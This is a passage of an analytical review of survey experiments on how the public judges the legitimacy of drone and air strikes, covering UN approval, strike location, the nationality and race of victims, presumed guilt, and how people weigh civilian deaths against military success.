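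Lushenko had defended his approach two years before the review. He treats legitimacy as people's belief that a country's conduct in war is appropriate. He acknowledges critics who think this is close to a tautology, since it makes a strike legitimate to someone because that person thinks it is. He answers that the belief has political consequences, because the public does not dispute security policies that it considers appropriate. That is a good reason to measure the belief, but it does not answer Chapa's objection that respondents may have been rating two different things.

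Chapa's last complaint about the design is that every version, including the control, involved a drone. He points out that Lushenko and Raman's categories could equally describe the 2006 strike on Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in Iraq, in which F-16 pilots dropped the bombs. The French preference for approved strikes may therefore apply to air strikes of any kind. Comparing drones with piloted aircraft would settle this, and CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016) had already examined when Americans prefer one to the other. This is a minor problem for the question of location and approval, however, because the contrasts between the eight groups remain valid even if they are not specific to drones.

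Using a fictional country has a larger drawback, because people may not apply the same rules to their own country as to Country X. Respondents in the 2022 study of UN approval were lenient towards American strikes, so the Americans who wanted outside approval when Country X killed a civilian might not ask it of their own air force. Chapa notes that each public approved of its own country's way of using drones even with the country's name hidden. Respondents may have agreed with the practice itself, or they may have recognised their own country in the description.

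The two studies of French and American respondents may not be independent. Lushenko describes them as separate survey experiments, but each questioned about 1,800 people in the same two countries, and the same people may have answered both. Lushenko, Brookings and Hanchett do not give the fieldwork dates. Until the dates are known, the studies' agreement on outside approval should not count as a replication.

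### Location and the risk to civilians: US Army chaplains

Obama's near-certainty rule is the other kind of restraint, which a government imposes on itself. Obama announced it in 2013, but Lushenko and Raman established through interviews with former officials that it had taken effect in Pakistan in 2011. Chapa calls this finding a major contribution. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* credits the rule with reducing civilian deaths from about 13 a month to one or fewer, and with preventing nearly 300 deaths in all.

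The book also claims that the rule stopped up to 6,000 Pakistanis from becoming terrorists. This figure is based on the assumption that each civilian death creates twenty new terrorists. Chapa traced the ratio to a slide by a US Army colonel in Afghanistan. The slide gave no method and referred to Afghan insurgents, and Chapa calls the book's use of the ratio poor scholarship.

*Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2025) tested the rule and the location of strikes together. Army chaplains advise commanders on the morality of using force, and they have training in the ethics and law of war. In February 2024, 283 of them answered a survey about American drone strikes since 2001. The researchers randomly varied whether the strikes took place in declared or undeclared theatres, and whether commanders needed near certainty or only "reasonable certainty" about sparing civilians. A control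 group read only that the US military had used drones against terrorists abroad. The chaplains rated, from 1 to 5, how rightful and how legal the strikes were and how far they supported them. These are the changes in the average ratings relative to the control group:

| Location and standard | Rightful | Legal |
|---|---|---|
| Declared, near certainty | +7.3% | +7.2% |
| Declared, reasonable certainty | −5.9% | −1.8% |
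| Undeclared, near certainty | −7.8% | about −20% |
| Undeclared, reasonable certainty | −18.2% | about −20% |

Under the near-certainty standard, moving the strikes out of a declared theatre clearly lowered the ratings of both legality and morality. Outside declared theatres, the stricter standard did not make the strikes seem more legal. It may have made them seem less wrong, but the moral differences between the control group and the table's two middle rows could be due to chance. The pattern makes sense if the chaplains thought that protecting civilians could make a strike more humane without making it lawful. One wrote that "just because a matter is legal, does not always mean that it is moral".

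The chaplains considered strikes in declared theatres under the stricter standard the most legitimate, but they supported even these strikes less than their legitimacy ratings would suggest. A survey that measured only support would have missed much of their approval of how these strikes were conducted.

This is better evidence about location than the 2021 experiment provides, because the vignettes mentioned location explicitly. But they defined a declared theatre as one where the UN had approved the action and American troops were on the ground, and an undeclared theatre as one with neither. The vignettes therefore did not separate location from UN approval. A chaplain who thought strikes in undeclared theatres illegal may have objected to the lack of UN approval rather than to the place itself. The two parts of the definition can also conflict, as in Libya in 2011, where the UN authorised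 the intervention but the United States fought from the air.

The certainty standard has a similar problem. The vignettes linked near certainty to a likelihood of "no" civilian casualties and reasonable certainty to "some", so the chaplains may have reacted more to the expected deaths than to the standard. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not ask where the chaplains imagined the strikes. A chaplain who pictured Pakistan may have remembered the early years of the campaign there, when many civilians died.

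Chaplains are also an unusual group, and only 2% of this sample were women. People without legal training may not know what a declared theatre is, so they could react less to the term or misunderstand it.

A vignette could isolate the effect of location by placing the same strike on either side of a border. Suppose an al-Qaeda commander moves between two villages a few kilometres apart, one in Afghanistan during the American war there and one in Pakistan. The evidence, the purpose, the risk to civilians and the distance to the nearest American soldiers are the same in both versions, and neither mentions the UN. If people still judged the strike in Pakistan more harshly, the border would be the likely reason. They might be thinking of Pakistan's sovereignty or the risk of a wider war, and the researcher would have to ask which.

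### What approval tells people

Outside approval raised legitimacy in most of these experiments, but the kind of approval varied. The 2022 study asked about UN approval. The 2021 vignettes described allies in a military coalition and never mentioned the UN, although the Modern War Institute article applies the result to "international approval", "especially from the United Nations". *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* itself recommends that later studies specify who belongs to the coalition and test UN authorisation separately.

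People may value other governments' approval of a strike for different reasons. They may take it as a sign that the strike is lawful, in which case a legal opinion could replace it. They may think the strike is prudent because foreign officials have looked at the plan and found no serious mistake, in which case an independent check of the intelligence could replace it. Or they may want allied backing because it spreads the burden and the blame and makes retaliation against their own country less likely, which would require the support of other governments.

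Some evidence supports the legal interpretation. Brookings reported that international law stood out among the beliefs that seemed to explain Americans' legitimacy ratings. The French ratings reflected several beliefs. The strongest was that military force has a role in international affairs, which accounted for about 20% of their perceptions of legitimacy. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so the beliefs may not have caused the ratings. In *International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (2016), Kreps and Wallace also found that moral and legal concerns seemed to influence Americans' opinions of drone strikes more than security did.

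Kreps's experiment, which she described for Good Authority, a political science site, tested two parts of a strike's legality separately. She varied whether the strike had domestic or international legal authorisation, independently of whether it complied with the rules on distinguishing fighters from civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm. A strike can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

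The same method could test why UN approval matters to respondents. In one version of a vignette, the Security Council approves a strike. In another, a single permanent member vetoes it, but independent lawyers consider it lawful, allied intelligence services confirm the target, and twenty governments offer their support. If respondents rated the two strikes equally, UN approval would matter mainly for what it implies about law, care and backing. If they rated the vetoed strike lower, the UN's formal consent would have some value of its own, and a government could not replace it by gathering support from other governments.

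## The nationality and race of the people killed

On 30 September 2011, an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda propagandist and American citizen born in New Mexico. The same strike killed another American, Samir Khan, and a second strike two weeks later killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son (DW, *US admits to killing citizens*, 2013). In a letter to the Senate, the Department of Justice (2013) acknowledged four American deaths in such operations since 2009 but said that only al-Awlaki had been a specific target, citing his "direct personal involvement" in planning attacks on the United States. The department also said the operation was consistent with Yemeni sovereignty, which the lawyer John Bellinger took to mean that Yemen's government had consented.

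Much of the controversy concerned his citizenship. In March 2013 Gallup asked Americans whether their government should use drones against suspected terrorists, with the results that Davis and Newport (2013), in *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad*, report:

| Target | Strike abroad | Strike in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists | 65% | 25% |
| US citizens who are suspected terrorists | 41% | 13% |

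In Gallup's poll, support for drone strikes abroad was 24 percentage points lower when the targets were American citizens. Davis and Newport infer that fewer than half of Americans would in principle have supported the 2011 strike. But Gallup's question described the targets only as suspects, and the interviews took place a few weeks after a 13-hour Senate speech about whether the president could order a drone to kill an American citizen in the United States.

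A respondent may oppose killing a US citizen because she believes the Constitution entitles an American, but not a Yemeni, to a trial, rather than because she values a foreigner's life less. Mother Jones (2013) reported a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll in which 48% thought it illegal to target US citizens abroad with drones and 24% thought it legal. The question, which the Council on Foreign Relations reproduces, began "To the best of your knowledge", so it measured beliefs about the law rather than approval.

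The gap also depends on wording. In 2015, after news that a CIA strike in Pakistan had killed two Western hostages, the Associated Press and the polling firm GfK found that 60% of Americans favoured drone strikes on members of groups such as al-Qaeda. Yet 73% called the strikes acceptable if the targets included American members. Just Security's *American Support for Drone Strikes Plummets When Innocent US Civilians Killed* notes that people call things acceptable more readily than they favour them. The poll also described the targets as "members" of terrorist groups, while Gallup called them "suspected" terrorists, which leaves room for doubt about their guilt. Only 47% found strikes acceptable if they might kill innocent Americans. The pollsters didn't ask about innocent foreigners, so the poll can't show whether people object more when the bystanders are American.

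If people do accept a foreigner's death more easily, it may be because they feel less empathy for him, presume he is guilty, or think his death harms their country less.

### Skin colour and the drone's camera

Critics of American drone strikes often claim that the public tolerates them because the dead are not white. The journalist Glenn Greenwald asked whether anyone doubted that the reaction would be "drastically different" if drones were killing white British teenagers. Researchers can't settle this by studying real strikes, because nearly all took place in countries where most people are brown or black. Lushenko, Keith Carter and Srinjoy Bose therefore ran an experiment in February 2023, which they described for the Modern War Institute.

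Each respondent saw a drone image of the target. It was either a photograph that the researchers had altered to give him brown, black or white skin, or a black-and-white image like those from infrared sensors, which show no skin colour. The accompanying text placed the strike in Estonia, Peru or South Africa, or named no country. Respondents then rated their support for the strike from 1 to 5.

Neither the target's skin colour nor the country affected support for drone strikes in the way the critics predict. Support was highest when respondents knew neither. Americans who scored high on racial resentment, a scale designed to capture anti-Black views, supported strikes more than others did, but showed no preference for strikes on darker-skinned targets. Respondents also considered the accuracy of the intelligence, the likely civilian casualties and the threat to the United States.

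The article reports the direction of these effects but not their size or the number of respondents. The experiment combined four images with four locations to make sixteen versions, so it could have missed a modest racial preference unless the sample was large.

The results from the group given no details are also hard to interpret. An American who reads about a drone strike in an unnamed country probably imagines somewhere like Yemen or Afghanistan, where real strikes took place. An American strike in Estonia, Peru or South Africa would be unexpected. Support might fall when one of these countries is named because the strike seems strange, or because the target no longer fits the respondent's idea of a terrorist. The second explanation is close to what the critics allege. The experiment also varied the appearance of the intended target, whereas Greenwald was talking about innocent people.

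The researchers think that details humanise the target. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) reports that in a later experiment, which also varied the target's sex and gender role, support was again highest in the group that received no such details. Lushenko and his colleagues have since designed a direct test of whether drones dehumanise the people they target. It separates "animalistic" dehumanisation, in which words liken people to animals, from the "mechanistic" kind, in which images reduce them to objects or data. It also varies whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. Lushenko expects the images to have more influence than the words. The team surveyed representative samples of Americans and Israelis, but neither his article nor the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, *Dehumanization and Public Support for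 Emerging Technologies* (2026), reports any results, so the claim that drones win public support by dehumanising their targets remains untested.

### Attacking and helping countries of another race

Researchers have also varied the race of a whole country's population. Americans are less willing to attack democracies than other states. In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue that much of this reluctance is racial, because the word "democracy" makes people picture a white population. In one survey, they told some respondents that the country was mostly white and others that it was mostly nonwhite.

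Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and found no statistically significant effect of race on support for military strikes. If race had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one they found would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Support was lower when the target country was a democracy, by about the same amount whether or not respondents knew its racial makeup. Tomz and Weeks also re-examined the survey by Dafoe and his colleagues on what people assume when they read a vignette. A small share of respondents associated democracy with a mostly white population. When asked directly, 16% thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6% for a nondemocracy.

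Inkstick, a foreign policy magazine, reports that white Americans with racist beliefs are more likely to favour military aggression over diplomacy when they perceive a country's residents as nonwhite. The surveys behind this finding did not randomly assign the race of a country's residents, so other differences between the countries may explain it.

Race has a clearer effect on decisions about whom to help. *More Equal than Others* used AI-generated images to vary the race of the people in an imaginary country under invasion. White Americans supported the country less if its people were mostly Arab or Asian, but not if they were mostly black. Race also biased their estimates of the country's material capabilities, so some may have doubted that help would work. In a second experiment, respondents generally sided with invaded countries, but less so, and sometimes not at all, if the victims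 were of a different race or religion from their own. Even if race doesn't make people more willing to bomb a country, it may make them care less when somebody else bombs it.

### Empathy for an ally's civilians

Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024), in *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement in an ally*, surveyed 2,020 Americans repeatedly during the war in Ukraine and asked which aspect of it they heard about most in the news. In the next round, people who had named civilian casualties agreed slightly more that the war was a fight for democracy. But people who already sympathised with Ukraine may have paid more attention to such news.

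The researchers therefore ran experiments in which some participants read that the war had killed or injured over 100,000 Ukrainian civilians. In two of them, the comparison group read only that the situation was complicated. In another, it read about an equal number of military casualties. News of civilian casualties raised support for American aid slightly but consistently, by 0.24, 0.18 and 0.22 points respectively on a seven-point scale.

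To test whether empathy was responsible, the researchers asked respondents how they felt about the victims and used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into steps. In the second experiment, the casualty text raised empathy by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and each extra point of empathy was associated with 0.48 points more support. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 0.3 points through empathy.

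That is more than the 0.18 points by which the text raised support, so either another reaction lowered support or the calculation exaggerates the role of empathy. The researchers randomly assigned the text but not empathy, so anger at Russia could have raised both empathy and support. Respondents also answered the questions about aid first, and some may then have reported feelings that matched their answers. The researchers checked this by comparing models with the steps in different orders, and the one in which empathy came before support fitted the data best. This makes the reverse order less plausible, but it doesn't rule out a common cause such as anger.

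Only the last experiment, which used a conjoint design, compared allies with adversaries. In it, 300 people read about pairs of imaginary wars, each between an American ally and an American adversary. Raising the ally's civilian casualties from none to 100,000 made respondents about 40 points more likely to support it. The same increase on the adversary's side had no significant effect. Kraitzman and colleagues conclude that civilian suffering increases support for American involvement only if the victims belong to an ally.

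The experiment does not quite establish this. Respondents could support only the allies, so those who pitied the adversary's civilians could not ask for help for them. They could only withdraw support from the ally that was killing those civilians, and few people seem to have done so. The experiment measured empathy only for the allies, so it cannot show that respondents felt less for the other side. The attacker also changed along with the victims, since adversaries killed the ally's civilians and allies killed the adversary's. Respondents may have been excusing a friendly attacker rather than caring less about the people it killed.

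### The presumption of guilt

People may also approve of a strike because they assume that everyone it killed was an enemy. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, tested this with a dilemma about an American pilot in Iraq. The pilot has found someone who makes chemical weapons for Islamic State (ISIS) in a farmhouse, but a second person is also inside. The researchers varied who that person was and asked 464 Americans in 2016 whether the pilot should fire.

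The share who said yes was 77.9% if the second person was another ISIS soldier, 58.5% if nobody knew anything about him, and 24.2% if he was an innocent farmer. In a later survey of 93 Americans who read only about the unidentified person, 61% thought he belonged to ISIS. On average, those who wanted the pilot to fire put the chance of this at 71%, and the others put it at 46%.

Respondents may have decided to fire first and assumed the bystander's guilt afterwards to justify it. To check, the researchers told another group how likely he was to be in ISIS, from no chance to certainty. Higher odds increased support for firing, so beliefs about guilt do affect the decision. But about 30% would have fired even when the text made clear that he was a civilian. In written answers to one of the earlier surveys, the most common defence of firing was that killing the weapons maker would save more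 lives.

Americans reacted similarly to an imaginary war between "Nibia" and the "Sorovia Federation", in which they had no side to favour. In both the real and imaginary conflicts, they put the chance that the unidentified person was a fighter at about 56%, a slight presumption of guilt.

British respondents were more cautious in a 2022 survey of 297 people. Among those who read about the unidentified person, 32.5% would have fired, not significantly more than among those who read about the innocent farmer. Only 37% thought the unidentified person belonged to ISIS. Danielson and colleagues point to weaker British support for "total war", the view that civilians on the enemy's side are legitimate targets. That view was correlated with support for bombing in both countries, but the researchers didn't randomly assign it, and the American and British surveys took place years apart.

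One of their experiments varied the bystander's nationality and guilt separately. The bystander was an Iraqi or Swedish reporter who wrote either to support ISIS or to inform the world about it. Among 579 Americans, guilt strongly affected the decision to fire, but nationality had no detectable effect. The researchers had expected people to spare the innocent Swede more often than the innocent Iraqi.

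With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the estimated difference between nationalities extends up to 8 points either way, so a small preference for the Swede remains possible. Both men were foreigners to the people judging them, so the experiment did not test how Americans would treat a fellow citizen. Because every version stated the reporter's loyalties, the experiment also could not show whether people are quicker to presume an Iraqi guilty when they know nothing about him.

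### Human rights abuses by allies

Two survey experiments in the United States tested whether people excuse an ally that abuses its own citizens, as they would if they cared about victims only when it suited their country's interests. The first had 1,000 respondents in late 2022, and the second had 4,002 in September 2023. In the scenario, which came from earlier work by Tomz and Weeks, a country is six months from its first nuclear bomb, and the United States could attack the sites where that country is developing the weapon. The researchers varied whether the country imprisoned or tortured citizens for their beliefs, and whether it had a military alliance with the United States.

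Neither survey found a double standard in which abuses mattered less when an ally committed them. In the larger survey, abuses raised support for an attack by 8.6 points if the country was not an ally and by 12.6 points if it was. The difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Americans were somewhat less willing overall to attack allies. The difference was clear on a five-point scale of support, but not statistically significant when the researchers counted only whether respondents favoured an attack. This result shows some partiality towards allies, but not a special exemption for their abuses.

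The alliance in this scenario offered the United States little. The country traded little with the United States, was half as strong, and had unclear motives for building the bomb. People might be more lenient toward an ally that hosted American bases or supplied oil, and earlier studies found them less willing to impose sanctions or cut aid when the abuser was a strategic partner. Sanctions against a partner have an obvious downside, while destroying an ally's nuclear sites might seem to make Americans safer.

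These results are compatible with those of Kraitzman and colleagues. In the human rights experiments, Americans responded to a government's cruelty towards its own people whether or not that government was an ally. In the conjoint experiment, the victims were on the side fighting a friend of the United States. People may object to torture wherever it happens and still ignore civilian deaths on the enemy's side of a war.

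### Telling the explanations apart

None of these experiments separates the effects of empathy, presumed guilt and strategic interest. The reporter experiment comes closest, because it varied the bystander's nationality and guilt independently while keeping the attacker and intended target the same. A fuller version would add people whose guilt is unknown and specify the possible strategic consequences of their deaths.

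Suppose an American drone kills a bomb-maker and the person standing next to him. That person comes either from an allied country or from an adversary. Some respondents learn nothing more about him, while others read that investigators have confirmed he was an uninvolved civilian. Separately, some read nothing about the consequences, while others read that his government will never learn of his death and that it will not affect relations with the United States. If approval is higher when the dead man comes from the adversary, each explanation predicts a different remedy:

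| Explanation | What should reduce the gap in approval |
|---|---|
| Presumption of guilt | Confirming that he was a civilian |
| Strategic interest | Ruling out diplomatic consequences |
| Weaker empathy | Neither of these, but perhaps details about his life and family |

Personal details about the man killed should appear only in versions that have already stated he was innocent. Otherwise, a sentence about his children might make him seem less like a fighter, and the researcher would mistake that for an effect of empathy.

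Comparing two foreigners also avoids the legal complication of al-Awlaki's case. If one of the victims were American, respondents might object to that killing because a government has special duties to its own citizens, even if they felt equally sorry for both victims. A researcher could add an American victim, but would have to ask about those duties separately.

The survey would need about 6,100 respondents to estimate how much confirming innocence changes the gap, to within 5 percentage points either way, if approval is near 50%. That is more than ten times the number who judged the Iraqi and Swedish reporters.

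## How many civilians are killed

People approve less of a strike the more civilians they expect it to kill, but approval falls far more slowly than the death toll rises. Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans and 2,600 Britons in early 2010. In one experiment, respondents read that their own government wanted to bomb factories in a country that was secretly developing nuclear weapons. The story included an expert's prediction of about 100 civilian deaths, a prediction of about 3,000, or no prediction. In another experiment, the target was Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant, and the expert predicted 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 deaths. Respondents rated their support from 0 to 6, and the table shows how much the predictions changed their ratings.

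| Predicted civilian deaths | Compared with | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No prediction | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| 3,000 | No prediction | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| 500 | 50 deaths | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| 5,000 | 50 deaths | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| 50,000 | 50 deaths | −0.36 | −0.52 |

British support fell by 0.52 points between 50 and 50,000 deaths, and a constant loss of about 0.17 points for every tenfold increase in deaths fits the figures much better than a constant loss per death. Support fell by 0.20 points between 50 and 500 deaths, some forty times the 0.005 points expected if every death had counted equally. American support dropped at first and then nearly levelled off, and its further fall between 500 and 50,000 deaths could be due to chance.

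Psychologists call this flattening "numbing" because they think large numbers of deaths stop meaning much to people. Average approval could also flatten because people have different fixed limits on the deaths they will accept. For example, if some people rejected any strike that killed more than 100 civilians and everyone else accepted any number, approval would fall as the toll passed 100 and then stay level. We cannot tell from these experiments which explanation is right, because each respondent saw only one death toll in each story.

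They also can't show whether approval drops sharply at the first death, because nobody compared one death with none. The nearest comparison is between 100 deaths and no prediction, though people who read no prediction may have assumed that bombing a factory would kill somebody. The difference in approval was borderline significant among Americans and indistinguishable from zero among Britons.

### Precise weapons and higher expectations

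Governments often defend armed drones by saying that they spare bystanders. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested how such claims affect people's reactions when bystanders die anyway. In the summer of 2013, Americans recruited online read about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts near civilian homes in Pakistan. The stories differed in the weapon and in the share of civilians among those killed in similar attacks the year before. Respondents said whether they approved of the plan, and then all of them learned that the attack had killed the insurgents and some civilians.

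| Weapon | Civilians among earlier dead | Disapproval of the plan (1 to 4) | Change in dissatisfaction after the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with guided missiles | 3% | 2.36 | +0.63 |
| Crewed aircraft with guided missiles | 3% | 2.32 | +0.59 |
| Crewed aircraft with bombs | 35% | 3.01 | −0.09 |
| Crewed aircraft with bombs | 50% | 3.14 | −0.09 |

Disapproval rose steeply as the share of civilians went from 3% to 35% but only a little from 35% to 50%, which also suggests that it levels off. But the less precise attacks also used bombs with a larger blast, dropped from aircraft at high altitude, so the share of civilians was not the only difference between the attacks.

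The last column shows that the same news disappointed people more if they had expected a clean strike. They had approved more of the plan at the start, so they may not have ended up less satisfied than the others. Walsh and Schulzke also asked how much the United States should pay the victims' families. Respondents who had read about the drone suggested about $30,000 on average, compared with about $27,000 from those who had read about imprecise attacks. Those who had read about the equally precise crewed aircraft offered no more than the groups who had read about bombs, so precision alone does not explain the drone group's higher figure. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that even a remote risk to a pilot makes people less willing to pay for civilian deaths.

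### What people would give up to spare civilians

The experiments so far mostly show that people dislike civilian deaths. To measure how much, an experiment has to require respondents to give something up to spare civilians. Dill and Schubiger (2021), in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, did this with a conjoint experiment on 3,000 Americans in August 2017. Respondents read that the United States had invaded Esor, an imaginary country that sheltered terrorists. Some also read that the terrorists were about to attack the United States, and others that intelligence had found no such threat. Each respondent then made five choices, each between two possible attacks.

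The attacks varied in their target, their contribution to victory, the expected number of civilian deaths (0–2, 20–22, 200–220 or 2,000–2,200), and how much those civilians were helping Esor's war. These are some of the effects on the chance that respondents chose an attack:

| Change in the attack | Effect |
|---|---|
| At least 2,000 civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −31 points |
| Crucial instead of insignificant for victory | +20 points |
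| Target is a military power plant instead of a civilian official | +10 points |
| Target is a military commander instead of a civilian official | +8 points |

When an attack was crucial to victory, the added support offset less than two-thirds of the support lost through 2,000 civilian deaths. Respondents preferred military targets, as the legal rule of distinction requires, although the experiment never mentioned law. Whether the civilians worked in munitions factories or did nothing for the war made no clear difference to respondents' choices. A terrorist threat made people more willing to support attacks in general but did not change how they weighed civilian deaths.

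International law's rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Dill and Schubiger tested whether deaths mattered less to respondents when an attack contributed more to victory, as this rule would imply, and found no clear sign that they did. Johns and Davies found something similar. Their respondents supported the strike on Bushehr more if it would delay Iran's nuclear programme by ten years instead of one, but deaths reduced support by about as much in both cases.

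This test may be too strict. Someone who adds points for military value and subtracts points for deaths will accept more deaths from a more valuable attack, which is roughly what proportionality requires. But their answers would show no interaction between military value and deaths, because each extra death lowers the score by the same amount whatever the attack achieves. The results therefore do not show that people ignore proportionality.

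#### A price in mission success

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) provide figures that can be used to estimate how people weigh deaths against other features of a strike. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans about a hypothetical conflict in which Japan faced both China and Russia in the East China Sea. The American military was considering strikes on a Chinese or Russian factory that made weapons for warships. Each respondent judged ten pairs of strikes, which varied in the country, the type of weapon, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people they would kill ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

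Respondents approved of 31.5% of the strikes that would kill some people, 21.4% of those that would kill many and 16.3% of those that would kill a massive number. They approved of 26.5% of the strikes with the higher chance of success and 19.8% of the others. On a five-point scale of approval, going from "some" to "many" deaths cost 0.326 points, while the extra 30 percentage points of success added 0.179. The loss of success that would lower approval by as much as the additional deaths is therefore

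30 × 0.326 / 0.179 ≈ 55 percentage points.

An average respondent would find a strike that was 95% certain to work and killed "many" people about as acceptable as one that was 40% certain to work and killed "some". The standard errors of the two estimates imply a 95% interval of roughly 42 to 68 points for this 55-point difference in certainty, if the errors are independent. For conventional weapons alone, a similar calculation gives a difference of about 39 points.

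The survey included no chance of success below 65%, so both figures assume that approval keeps falling at the same rate below that level. Approval might fall much faster for a strike that would probably fail. The result is more reliable within the tested range, where reducing deaths from "many" to "some" would raise approval by about 0.15 points even if the chance of success fell from 95% to 65%. When choosing between two strikes, respondents were also 23 percentage points more likely to choose one with few deaths and a 65% chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95% chance.

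The vignette described an attack that would kill "people", but didn't specify that they were civilians. Many readers would have pictured factory workers, but some may have pictured soldiers guarding the site. The vignette also didn't give the number of deaths, so nobody can convert the 55 points into a figure per death.

In another conjoint experiment, success mattered slightly more than civilian casualties. Walsh and Schulzke asked 1,000 Americans to imagine being secretary of defense and to choose between attacks. A high rather than low likelihood of civilian casualties reduced an attack's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, while a high rather than low likelihood of success raised it by 18. But a "high likelihood" of casualties could mean one almost certain death, which is far milder than the 2,000 deaths in Dill and Schubiger's survey. The measured trade-off between lives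 and success depends heavily on which levels of each the researcher offers.

#### Where drones rank

Walsh and Schulzke's respondents chose drone strikes 7 points more often than attacks by ground troops. They preferred drones to crewed aircraft by only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. A moderate or high chance of success affected their choices more than whether the attack used drones or soldiers, and so did a high risk to civilians. Replacing troops with drones could therefore make an attack more popular, but not enough to offset a large increase in the danger to civilians.

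Allison and colleagues compared six other types of weapon. Compared with conventional weapons, approval was 0.24 points lower for cluster munitions, 0.73 for chemical weapons, 0.76 for biological weapons and 0.91 for nuclear weapons. Approval of cyber attacks was 0.06 points higher, a difference within the range of chance. Using a nuclear weapon instead of a conventional one lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount", which lowered it by 0.57 points.

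Allison and colleagues conclude that people have moral objections to certain weapons regardless of the death toll. That is plausible, but it is hard to be sure because the death tolls in the study were vague. A reader may imagine far more deaths when told that a nuclear bomb will kill "many" people than when told the same about a conventional missile. In that case, some of the objection to the weapon is an objection to the deaths. Exact numbers would have reduced this problem, but the researchers avoided them, partly because commanders rarely know such numbers in advance.

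They also found that a massive death toll reduced approval of nuclear strikes by only 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for conventional strikes. They suggest that respondents already associated nuclear weapons with mass death. Approval of nuclear strikes also had little room to fall, since it was already about 1.8 on a scale whose lowest point is 1.

None of these conjoint experiments included an autonomous weapon. Walsh and Schulzke predicted in 2018 that autonomous drones would almost certainly be less popular than remotely operated ones, but they did not test this. A lower death toll might be enough to make autonomous weapons acceptable if people react to them as they do to cyber attacks, but it might do little if they react as they do to chemical weapons.

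### Accidental, foreseen and intended deaths

Stephen Roblin's Cornell dissertation, described in Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*, tested whether intent affects how Americans react to civilian deaths. In six survey experiments, two with nationally representative samples, he told respondents that the deaths were accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for using force was highest when the deaths were accidental, lower when they were foreseeable and lowest when they were intentional. Respondents remained concerned about civilians even when a strike was militarily effective, though effectiveness influenced how strongly they reacted.

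Roblin believes that people judge wars by innate moral intuitions, the same ones they apply to bystanders in any setting, rather than by rules learned from international law. Dill and Schubiger lean the other way. They suggest that people may have absorbed some of the content of the laws of war from years of public debate in legal terms, although only 7% of their respondents claimed to know a lot about what those laws demand and 45% knew only that they exist.

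Most of the evidence fits both accounts, since law and ordinary morality both condemn the deliberate killing of civilians. The accounts differ more over foreseen deaths. The law permits an attack that will predictably kill civilians if commanders take precautions and the deaths are not excessive. Someone who had absorbed the law would therefore see a large difference between intended and foreseen deaths, but a much smaller one between foreseen deaths and accidents. Roblin's finding that support already falls when deaths become foreseeable therefore favours moral intuition. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the fall, which Inkstick does not report, and on whether respondents assumed that the commanders had been careless.

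Many real deaths belong in this middle category. Roblin started from a 2021 New York Times investigation in which Azmat Khan and her colleagues examined more than 1,300 military documents on American air strikes. Khan described "an institutional acceptance of an inevitable collateral toll". Even if no pilot wanted to kill a civilian, the deaths as a whole were foreseeable.

The number of civilian deaths also affects whether people think the attacker intended them. Allison and colleagues cite research by Traven and others that found Americans are likely to think high collateral damage was intentional. Part of the drop in approval at high death tolls may therefore be because people suspect the attacker meant to kill civilians, or at least did not care whether they died.

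Victims may also judge attacks by more than the harm they cause. *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality* (2019) drew on interviews with 87 Afghans harmed by coalition attacks and found that moral principles informed their attitudes to what had happened to them.

### Political ideology and the acceptable number

Individual views differ widely around the average. *Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*, by Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, compared left-wing and right-wing respondents in six studies in Israel and the United States. In most of these studies, according to *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (Petrova, 2026), participants read about a country that had been attacked and was preparing to strike the enemy's military headquarters in a populated area. They then stated the maximum number of unintended civilian deaths they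 would find morally acceptable. This question measures each person's limit directly, which a survey that shows everyone a single death toll cannot do.

People on the right consistently named higher numbers than people on the left. Every scenario was a war of self-defence, so the gap did not come from disagreement over whether the war was justified. The researchers also asked how many deaths participants considered unavoidable, to separate moral limits from beliefs about military necessity. The gap appeared with real adversaries, strategic partners and fictional countries. It also appeared when participants imagined themselves as neutral observers, so loyalty to the attacking side cannot fully explain it.

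The best explanation the researchers found for the gap was that left-wing participants cared more about harm and fairness to individuals. Right-wing participants placed more weight on loyalty and authority, but this explained less of the gap. These findings are correlational. The researchers also tested conformity as an explanation, using an experiment in the last study. Some participants saw data suggesting that their political group strongly opposed civilian casualties, while others saw data suggesting that it largely accepted them. The data changed what participants thought their peers believed, but not how many deaths they accepted themselves.

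One of the studies took place as the war between Israel and Hamas broke out in late 2023. The gap between left and right persisted even though national solidarity was high. Participants probably saw all the real adversaries in the scenarios as less democratic than their own countries, so the results may not extend to a war between two democracies.

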